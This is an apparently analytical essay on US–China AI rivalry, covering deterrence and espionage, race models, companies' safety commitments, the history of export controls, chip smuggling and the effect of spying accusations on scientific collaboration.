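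*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives reassurance a large role in its proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The paper predicts that rivals will sabotage any state that tries to dominate the world through AI, starting with covert hacking and escalating, if necessary, to missile strikes on data centers. If every state expects this, none should try. Deterrence then requires each state to be able to tell a rival's bid for dominance from a data center that merely serves customers, and spying is one way to do that. The paper compares the resulting openness to the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed flights showed that neither side was hiding missile deployments.

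They therefore don't want American AI companies to shut out Chinese intelligence completely. They think doing so would take years, drive away Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most of these companies, and make sabotage more likely, presumably because a sealed project looks like a bid for dominance.

The access that lets a spy judge a rival's progress also lets the spy steal the model. Hendrycks and colleagues partly recognize this by classing the theft of model weights with covert sabotage, one step above ordinary spying. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, notes that watching a rival is hard to distinguish from stealing to get ahead of it. An American company that finds a Chinese agent on its network can't easily tell which the agent was doing.

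Spies can also misjudge a rival. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when the chips are meant for a national cloud-computing service. Spies could just as easily underestimate a rival's progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which a spy who counted only chips and data centers would miss.

 

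The commentary adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that there are many laboratories to watch. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Its premise is that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. That premise could well be true even if spies can't tell when a rival is doing this.

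Fudenberg and Koh's two papers partly support the idea that spying can reassure rivals. In the pacing model, restraint is harder when companies keep new models secret before release, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of danger, joint restraint lasts only if that delay is short, so a spy who revealed the models sooner could help. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, faster detection also reduces what each firm loses by waiting until the other has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small increase in transparency can ruin an agreement that a large increase would restore. Agreed inspections could reassure rivals with less theft, though they too can leak secrets.

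### Where the models fit AI badly

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-placed team, and for an American AI company that team is often another American company. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of an American rival and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one, and copying halves the Chinese company's gap. If both rivals have an enmity of 0.3, the American rival limits the leader's safety to about 0.67 with or without the copying. If the Chinese company's enmity is 1, it sets the limit instead, and copying lowers the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2. The original model gives every team the same enmity, so it can't represent the second case.

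The model also assumes a single finish line and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But AI companies release new systems every few months, and a company in third place can cause an accident too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that sharing responsibility for safety between winner and loser makes both less careful, because each bears less of the consequences of its own shortcuts. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

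States and companies also have different stakes. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models count only their own lost profits as the cost of disaster, and they would be more careful if they counted everyone else's losses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does, arguing that the prize may be smaller than people assume and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If that is right, governments can lower the risk by persuading each other that losing would be bearable, which in the model means reducing e.

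### Whether AI companies cite their rivals

OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it promises to remain more protective than the other developer. A Chinese company that distilled an American model and released the result without safeguards could conceivably meet that condition, so copying could lead directly to weaker safeguards at OpenAI.

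Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but its new policy dropped the pledge. The stated reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Companies may be using rivals as an excuse, but the race model predicts this reasoning. Kaplan spoke of competitors in general, so his remark is evidence about narrow leads, not specifically about copying.

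Other companies' reasons are less clear. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July on an outside review that found leading developers had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Rivalry could explain that, but so could the cost of the protocols.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the rivalry explanation. In the experiment, pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behavior and early habits all led people to choose the risky kind, and their general taste for risk did not fully explain their choices. But the volunteers risked only their own payoffs, while an AI disaster would also hurt people who had no say.

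*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, even if it reduced growth. They were still close rivals, so a narrow lead doesn't always push companies to go faster. But endorsing a slower pace is much easier than pausing. In January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said he would prefer to slow down if everyone did, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

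## Did export controls imposed after theft disputes hold the rival back?

Export controls have usually delayed a rival without stopping it, and they have often hurt the country that imposed them too. Britain's bans on exporting textile machines did not keep cotton mills out of the United States. The 1946 law that shut Britain out of American nuclear secrets did nothing to slow the Soviet Union, whose spies already had the design. Today's controls on AI chips have a better chance of working because so few companies can make the chips. But Chinese companies get around them through smuggling and overseas data centers, and Beijing now limits the purchases that Washington permits.

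The four older episodes differ in who was copying whom. In the first, the Americans were the copiers.

| | British textile laws, 1774–1843 | US Atomic Energy Act, 1946–1958 | Western controls on machine tools, 1980s | US satellite rules, from 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law restricted | Machines, models, drawings, recruiting of artisans | Nuclear weapons data, even for allies | Precision machines for the Soviet bloc | Satellites, parts and technical help |
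| How it leaked | Emigrants' memories, smuggled parts | Fuchs's earlier spying, British veterans of Los Alamos | False license applications | European satellites without American parts |
| Cost to the country imposing it | Lost orders for machine makers | Friction with its closest ally | A trade quarrel with Japan and Norway | Lost satellite sales |
| What the other side did | Built its own mills | Britain built its own bomb | Used the machines on submarine propellers | Built its own satellites |

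### Samuel Slater's memory

Britain's laws against exporting skills and machinery predated its dispute with American mill owners. An act of 1719 punished anyone who recruited skilled artisans to work abroad, and artisans who ignored an order to come home could lose their property and their rights as subjects. Acts of 1774 and 1781 banned the export of textile tools and machines, and then of models and drawings.

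British customs officers could sometimes stop machines from leaving the country. In 1787 Tench Coxe, a Philadelphia merchant who later worked at the US Treasury, paid an agent to bring back models of Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines, and officials seized them. Two years later Samuel Slater sailed for New York without models or drawings, but he had served an apprenticeship in the Derbyshire mills of Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's former partner. He left without telling his employer.

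Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already owned spinning machines built by local craftsmen, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them with the help of a woodworker and a family of blacksmiths in Pawtucket, and by December 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power. Brown had lacked someone who knew from experience how the parts should fit together. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, did much the same as Slater a generation later. He toured British mills between 1810 and 1812, and by 1814 his company was running power looms in Massachusetts.

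The British laws probably delayed the Americans by some years. Coxe failed, Brown's machines were useless until Slater came, and the power loom reached Waltham decades after its invention. But American mills grew fastest when the Americans cut off trade themselves. President Jefferson's embargo of December 1807 kept out British cloth, which gave new American mills customers. Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin counted about 8,000 cotton spindles in mills built before 1808 and expected 80,000 by 1811. When peace brought British cloth back in 1815, many of the mills closed.

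British machine makers lost foreign orders because of the export bans, while smugglers shipped machines in pieces that customs officers could not identify. David Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977), the standard study of these laws, judges them largely ineffective. Parliament let artisans leave freely in 1824, began licensing some machine exports the next year, and dropped the remaining bans in 1843. Britain remained the world's leading cotton manufacturer despite the leaks and the repeal.

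### The law that cut off Britain

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear information, though nobody had accused Britain of stealing it. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa, defected with evidence of a spy ring. The story became public the following February, while the US Senate was working on the bill. Senators rewrote an early draft's section on the "dissemination of information" as one on the control of information. The new section made almost everything about producing nuclear weapons secret by default, with no exception for allies, even though Roosevelt had privately promised Churchill that their wartime cooperation would continue.

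The spy scandal was only one cause. Most senators did not know about Roosevelt's promise, and Senator Brien McMahon, who gave the act its popular name, later said the law would have been different if he had known. The arrest of the British spy Alan Nunn May in March 1946 probably hurt Britain's case too.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. About twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and remembered a good deal. They included William Penney, who led the project, and Fuchs, who helped with it until his arrest. The first British test came in October 1952. British ministers would very likely have wanted a bomb anyway, since the chiefs of staff had asked for one in 1945, but the act removed the cheaper option of relying on American help. Nobody can say how many years the act delayed the British bomb, because Britain was also short of money and did not start up its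 first plutonium reactor until 1950.

The United States also needed uranium from the Belgian Congo that Britain had a claim to. In January 1948, Britain gave up most of that claim, along with its wartime right to veto use of the bomb, in exchange for limited technical information. Talks on a fuller exchange collapsed when Fuchs confessed in 1950. This second spy case prolonged Britain's isolation, even though Britain was also a victim of the spying.

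Cooperation resumed after Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957 and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October. In 1958 Congress amended the law to allow sharing weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" of its own, which only Britain had. The two governments signed an agreement that July. Britain had shown that it could manage without the secrets, so there was less to protect, and Sputnik had made a capable ally more useful.

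### The milling machines of Toshiba and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Each government enforced the common list of forbidden goods through its own customs service.

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard four large milling machines that could shape a propeller blade by moving along nine axes. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so the paperwork described a simpler machine. In 1985 an employee of the trading company that had arranged the deal reported the sale to CoCom, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba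 Machine's denial. The American press reported the story in March 1987.

A smoother propeller makes less noise, and the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines mainly by listening. Pentagon officials said the submarines had become much quieter and blamed the sale of the four machines. Some members of Congress put the cost of restoring the American advantage at up to $30 billion. The machines surely helped the shipyard, because Soviet ones were not accurate enough. But quieter Soviet submarines had appeared before the machines arrived. The spy ring of John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had told Moscow how well the Americans could hear its submarines, which gave the Soviet navy a strong reason to make them quieter. A Norwegian police investigation in 1987 also found that French and other Western companies had sold the Soviet Union comparable equipment since the 1970s. The $30 billion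 is the cost of making up for all of these causes, so it overstates the damage the four machines did.

Several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's products. American companies that depended on Toshiba parts lobbied hard against a broad ban, and the one that became law in 1988 was much narrower. For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and barred federal agencies from buying from the parent companies, with exceptions. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan lengthened its prison terms for illegal exports.

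The more lasting result was that CoCom's members agreed in January 1988 to control fewer goods and enforce the rules better, under the slogan of higher fences around fewer items. That was a sensible response, because the list already prohibited the sale and the failure was in checking the license applications. The reforms weren't tested for long, since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and CoCom closed in 1994.

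### Satellites after Loral and Hughes

Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996. Engineers from the satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped work out why and passed their findings to the Chinese without the required license. Critics in Congress said that more reliable rockets also meant more reliable missiles. The companies later settled, Loral for $14 million and Hughes, with its successor Boeing, for $32 million. China's Long March rockets flew without a failure from late 1996 until 2009, but Chinese engineers had also overhauled their own quality control, so it is unclear how much the American help contributed.

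In 1998 Congress ordered commercial satellites put back on the munitions list, the State Department's register of arms. The order took effect in March 1999, two months before the release of the Cox Report, which is better known for its findings on warheads. Exporting a telecommunications satellite now required the same kind of license as exporting a weapon, even if the customer was in France. Ryan Zelnio's *The effects of export control on the space industry* (2006) put the average American share of the commercial satellite market at 83 percent before the change and 50 percent after it. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, American space companies estimated that the controls had cost them $1 billion to $2 billion in exports from 2009 to 2012.

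The rules can't account for the whole fall in market share. Orders collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended around 2001, and European manufacturers had been improving anyway. But the European company now called Thales Alenia Space found it worthwhile to sell satellites free of controlled American parts, which American manufacturers could not have offered. China launched several of them, starting in 2005.

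China also lost business, because most foreign satellites contained American parts, and its rockets had almost no foreign customers for about five years after 1999. It developed its own communications satellite and sold one each to Nigeria and Venezuela. China launched Nigeria's in 2007, but it failed the next year. In 2018 China launched more rockets into orbit than any other country. A 2012 study by the Defense and State Departments concluded that most communications satellites did not need munitions controls. Washington returned control of their export to the Commerce Department in 2014 but kept the ban on China.

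The Wolf Amendment of 2011 went further. It forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral work with China unless Congress approves or, in later versions, the agency certifies that the work carries no risk of leaking technology. China approved its human spaceflight program, including a space station, in 1992, so the amendment can't have created that plan, though it may have strengthened China's commitment to it. People often cite the station's completion in 2022 as proof that exclusion backfired.

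### How chips get through

The US government first justified its controls on AI chips, in October 2022, by citing China's military use of advanced computing, not theft. Accusations of copying and smuggling became more important later. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the controls have expanded steadily since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts."

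The first version had technical holes. As CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from a Washington think tank, explains, its drafters did not expect developers to train large models on great numbers of weaker chips, and they relied too much on the speed of the links between chips, which a manufacturer could lower on paper. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, designed versions with slower links for China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about two thousand of them. Washington closed that gap in October 2023. A month earlier the Chinese company Huawei had brought out a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and the controls were supposed to hold China at about 14.)

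Other Chinese companies bought chips through intermediaries or rented access to them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company under American sanctions, used banned Nvidia chips through cloud services. Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

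One case did end in guilty pleas. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had admitted smuggling in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, some relabeled with a made-up company's name. The same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put that into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now review license applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and checks on who will use the chips. Trump also imposed a 25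 percent duty on such chips as they pass through the United States.

A larger case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and no court has ruled on the suspicions.

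### The rule of November 16

Renting is often legal where buying isn't, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls it "a path of least resistance" around the controls. Commerce filed a new rule on November 16, 2026 that mostly addresses this, and it took effect three days later. A seller now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or owned from there. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 chips, a small installation by the standards of companies that train frontier models. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

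Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license, because officials think chips sent there are likely to end up elsewhere. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt, subject to reporting. The rule also formally repeals most of a Biden-era framework that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. The repeal removes the export category for model weights, the only export control written specifically for American models, even though the administration accuses China of extracting those models.

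The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had faced reports of a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials suspected of working for China. NPR could not verify the claims and reported that nobody knows whether she influenced his lobbying for looser controls (*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). China's government rejected the claims (PBS News, *China dismisses claims of spy plot involving Nvidia CEO Huang*, 2026).

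The dates do not quite fit the idea that the rule was a reaction to the scandal, although Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Intelligence officials brief Trump on Huang's relationship, according to *The New York Times* |
| January 12, 2026 | The House passes a bill to control remote access to chips |
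| May 31, 2026 | BIS confirms that license requirements follow Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| By late August 2026 | Officials are already drafting a remote-access rule |
| October 29, 2026 | *The New York Times* publishes its report on the relationship |
| Week of November 9 | Huang resigns |
| November 16, 2026 | Commerce files the rule |

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the House bill, and The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported the drafting, so officials wanted the rule before the public knew of the scandal. The scandal probably sped up its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of acting late on Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China,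 according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS (2026) unusually stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, so the scandal seems to have helped one side win an argument inside the administration. Private suspicion may also have influenced the drafting, since Trump had known about the relationship for months, but no published evidence shows this.

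### The chips that China won't let in

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. American officials had expected Chinese companies to rush to buy them.

Orders were low even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. Beijing was then considering whether to let Alibaba, ByteDance and others buy about 200,000, less than half of what they had asked for (Zafar, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August (Deccan Chronicle, citing Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import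 licenses*, 2026), but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. By November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong without import permission, according to the Russian trade site CNews (*Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге*, 2026).

Beijing is helping its chipmakers roughly as Jefferson's embargo helped American mills, by making it hard for their customers to buy the better foreign product. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, said the limited purchases were meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while self-sufficiency remained the goal. According to James's headline, Chinese-made chips are already cornering the home market. But a company can lead a protected market without making enough chips to fill it, and the training bottleneck implies that China does not yet have enough.

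### Do controls buy time or build a rival?

The case for controls rests on that bottleneck. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that H200 sales give China computing power it would otherwise lack, which helps it build better frontier models. Controls can still work even when many chips are smuggled, because smuggled chips cost more, come without the manufacturer's support and arrive in smaller numbers. Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones under the controls, but nobody knows how close they would be if their developers could buy chips freely.

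The opposing argument is that controls push China to replace American suppliers permanently. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 rules as a bet that time favored the United States, even as China sped up its search for substitutes. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei. Now they have to, which gives Huawei the revenue and feedback it needs to improve.

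The H200 episode partly tests this argument. Washington loosened the controls and China did not go back to depending on Nvidia, so selling chips no longer prevents self-reliance, if it ever did. This strengthens the case for controls, because the harm critics warned of has already happened and tightening would add little to it. But it also suggests that the controls of 2022 and 2023 helped bring about a policy of self-reliance that Washington can't now reverse by relaxing them. China had been subsidizing its chip industry since well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up the policy more than they created it.

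The chip controls have cost the United States less than the satellite rules did. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 when Washington blocked a chip it had designed for China, but its total sales kept growing because buyers elsewhere had no European alternative as good. The November rule could slowly raise the cost. A Malaysian-owned data center now needs a license for chips that an American-owned one next door can buy without one, and Huawei would gladly sell to the Malaysian owner. The satellite rules lost American companies business in a similar way, by burdening customers who were never the target.

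Controls on the machines that make chips may matter more than controls on the chips. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since 2019 the Dutch government has not let it ship any of them to China. As with the machines in the Toshiba case, a few can supply a whole industry, so one diverted machine would do far more harm than a crate of smuggled processors. US senators now want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, whereas CoCom tried to align allies' export controls by agreement.

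Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of such a machine in Shenzhen. Like Slater, the engineers carried the knowledge in their heads, but a lithography machine also needs mirrors and lasers that very few companies can make, and the prototype had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If they are right, the ban will have held China back for about eleven years.

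## What did accusations do to scientists and shared research?

Because of suspicions of spying for China, many scientists in the United States have lost their jobs or stopped wanting to work with Chinese colleagues, including people nobody ever proved to be spies. The US government barred the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen from working in his field, and he went on to lead China's missile program. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department convicted some spies and also charged professors over grant paperwork. Researchers estimate that citations to the work of American biomedical scientists with Chinese co-authors fell by about a tenth after the crackdown began. Nobody has measured how much theft the crackdown prevented.

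### Qian Xuesen

Qian, whose name older sources spell Tsien Hsue-shen, came to the United States from Shanghai in 1935 to study aerodynamics and earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)* lists him in the founding team of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question Nazi scientists. In 1949 he took charge of Caltech's jet propulsion center and applied for American citizenship, according to Macmillan's college textbook *The American Promise*.

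The US government revoked Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950. According to Seton Hall University, the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party because he had befriended pro-Communist students in the 1930s. Qian denied it and prepared to leave for China. Customs agents seized his papers, and newspapers reported that they contained secret codes, though some of these were tables of logarithms.

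Immigration officers held Qian Xuesen near Los Angeles for about two weeks. For the next five years, the government maintained that it should deport him as a Communist, but also that he knew too much to leave. It let him go in 1955, when China was releasing captured American airmen. In *Qian Xuesen*, Qi describes his release as an exchange for the airmen.

Prosecutors never charged Qian with espionage, but he remained under suspicion despite the lack of evidence. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing stated that he had worked on the Titan missile and taken its technology to China. Aftergood (2008) pointed out in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* that the first Titan contract dates from October 1955, a month after Qian left the United States.

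China put Qian in charge of its new missile institute in 1956. The Soviet Union supplied missiles and engineers in the early years, so China would probably have built missiles without him, but later. His citizenship application suggests he would have stayed in California if left alone, though that is also a guess. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had pressed for Qian's detention, later called driving him out the stupidest thing the country ever did.

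### Wen Ho Lee

Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, came under suspicion because China had obtained secret information about the W88, a warhead on American submarine missiles. Energy Department investigators decided that the leak had probably come from Los Alamos and that Lee was the likely source. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) found that the FBI relied almost completely on the Energy Department's inquiry. By September 1999 the government was quietly looking elsewhere for the source of the leak.

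Investigators did find that between 1993 and 1997 Lee had moved more than 800 megabytes of weapons data, equivalent to over 400,000 pages, through an unclassified network and onto portable tapes, some of which are still missing. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling the data. None was for espionage, but 39 carried a possible life sentence. A Los Alamos official testified that the codes could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands, and Judge James Parker denied bail. Lee spent the next nine months in solitary confinement, at times in shackles.

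The case fell apart in August 2000, when the lead FBI agent admitted errors in his earlier testimony and a veteran weapons designer testified that nearly all the physics in the files was already public. In September Lee pleaded guilty to one count. Parker apologized to Lee and released him, saying that he himself had been "led astray" by the executive branch in December. He also told Lee that 278 days of confinement was not an unjust punishment for his offense.

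The Senate report blamed both sides. It found that Lee had repeatedly lied to investigators. It also called the claim of ethnic profiling unfounded, although a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos had said that Lee's ethnicity was a major reason for the investigation. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), the laboratory's former director, calls Lee's security violations egregious but says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos in nearly thirty years. The scandal and the Cox Report helped end exchanges between US and Chinese weapons laboratories.

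*The New York Times* had made the case famous on March 6, 1999, with a front-page story that China had stolen nuclear secrets. *Rush to Judgment*, Fleeson's article in the *American Journalism Review*, describes how the coverage went wrong. The *Times* reported that Lee's Chinese research assistant had disappeared. A *Washington Post* reporter asked the Los Alamos press office about him and learned that he was a student at Penn State, whose website listed his name. At congressional hearings, charts of the alleged spying cited the *Times* in footnotes.

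On September 26, 2000, the *Times* conceded in a note to readers that "we fell short of our standards in our coverage of this story." The paper defended much of its reporting but said it should have been more skeptical of its sources and considered other explanations. In 2006 the government and five news organizations, including the *Times*, paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over the leaks.

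### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. Prosecutors increasingly used it for "research integrity" cases, in which scientists were accused of failing to tell American funding agencies about Chinese jobs or grants. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases, about three-quarters of which had not produced a conviction, as reported by The Daily Northwestern (2025). That share slightly overstates the initiative's failures, since some defendants were in China and others were awaiting trial.

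| Defendant | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun, Chinese intelligence officer | Trying to steal jet-engine secrets from General Electric | Convicted, 2021 |
| Xiaorong You, chemist | Stealing formulas for drink-can coatings | Convicted, 2021 |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard chemist | Lying about Chinese funding, and tax offenses | Convicted, 2021 |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee engineer | Hiding a post at a Chinese university | Acquitted, 2021 |
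| Gang Chen, MIT engineer | Omitting Chinese ties from a grant application | Charges dropped, 2022 |
| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas chemist | Hiding a post at a Chinese university | Convicted, 2022; judges threw out every count by 2024 |

Chen's laboratory closed and his research group broke up in the year before prosecutors dropped the case. Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, was convicted but avoided prison. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's Shenzhen campus, so his case also ended with China gaining a prominent scientist.

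The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on February 23, 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022), the department's national security chief, said that grouping cases by country had fed a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. He also cited a chilling effect on scientists. His division would now supervise research cases and consider whether the scientist had meant to deceive and whether the omission mattered. Scientists who voluntarily corrected the record would be less likely to face charges. Critics suspected that the department had dropped only the program's name. In 2024 the House passed a bill to create a similar program, but it never became law.

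Olsen did not think the threat had been exaggerated. In the same speech he said that the department had recently prosecuted four cases in which China sought secrets from Americans connected to the intelligence agencies, and that Chinese agents had stolen technology ranging from semiconductors to seeds. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, likewise describes hacking, insider theft and sham collaboration as parts of one Chinese campaign, though it grants that the movement of talent is legitimate and even beneficial. Allison Lerner, a former inspector general of the National Science Foundation, argues that the disclosure rules are more than a formality. She has a point, because an agency that doesn't know about a scientist's second employer can't judge whose interests the work serves.

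These arguments justify prosecuting spies and enforcing disclosure, but they are a weaker defense of doing both under one label. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, seven months before the initiative began, so catching him did not require it. A Georgetown analyst quoted in Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) wanted the department to separate research integrity from espionage, and Olsen eventually took roughly the same position.

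### What happened to shared research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began its own inquiries in August 2018. By July 2021 it had investigated at least 214 scientists, 90 percent of them over resources or activities in China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by comparing 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries.

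The difference-in-differences method compares how each group changed over time, because the two groups differed from the start. Scientists with Chinese ties averaged 5.9 biomedical papers a year in 2015–2018 and 5.8 in 2019–2021. The comparison group averaged 3.0 in both periods. Output among scientists with Chinese ties therefore fell by about 2 percent relative to the comparison group, and adjusting for ethnicity and earlier output barely changed that estimate. Citations to their biomedical papers fell by about 10 percent on the same comparison.

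The gap opened in 2019, before Covid, and was widest in fields that depended most on NIH money and Chinese partners. This makes Covid a less likely explanation, even though it disrupted work with China more than most. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that Chinese authors began citing American work less, while Americans went on citing Chinese work as before. Some of the 10 percent may therefore reflect this change in Chinese citations rather than a decline in the American papers themselves.

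Chinese scientists' work suffered too. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans but not Europeans with those who had done the reverse. The first group's citations fell by 6 percent and its papers in top journals by about 9 percent. China published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021, and by a rough calculation it would otherwise have published 72,000. Total Chinese output, however, was only about 4 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and a similar study found a considerably smaller effect on individual researchers. The upward trend in Chinese science continued.

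Part of the damage came from scientists backing away from collaborations before anyone had accused them. The Committee of 100 (2021), a Chinese American organization, and the University of Arizona surveyed 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Of those with recent China-related research, 16 percent had cut short a collaboration, and most of them said they wanted distance from Chinese colleagues because of the China Initiative.

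Other evidence points to a smaller change. Jenny Lee, who ran that survey, told the South China Morning Post's *US scientists keep ties with Chinese peers despite crackdown* that many academics had kept their Chinese partners by finding other funding or working in multinational teams. *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* reports that the share of NIH-funded papers with a foreign co-author fell from 34.1 percent in 2018 to 31.9 percent in 2023, but that figure covers all countries, and the fall for China could have been sharper.

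### Who left

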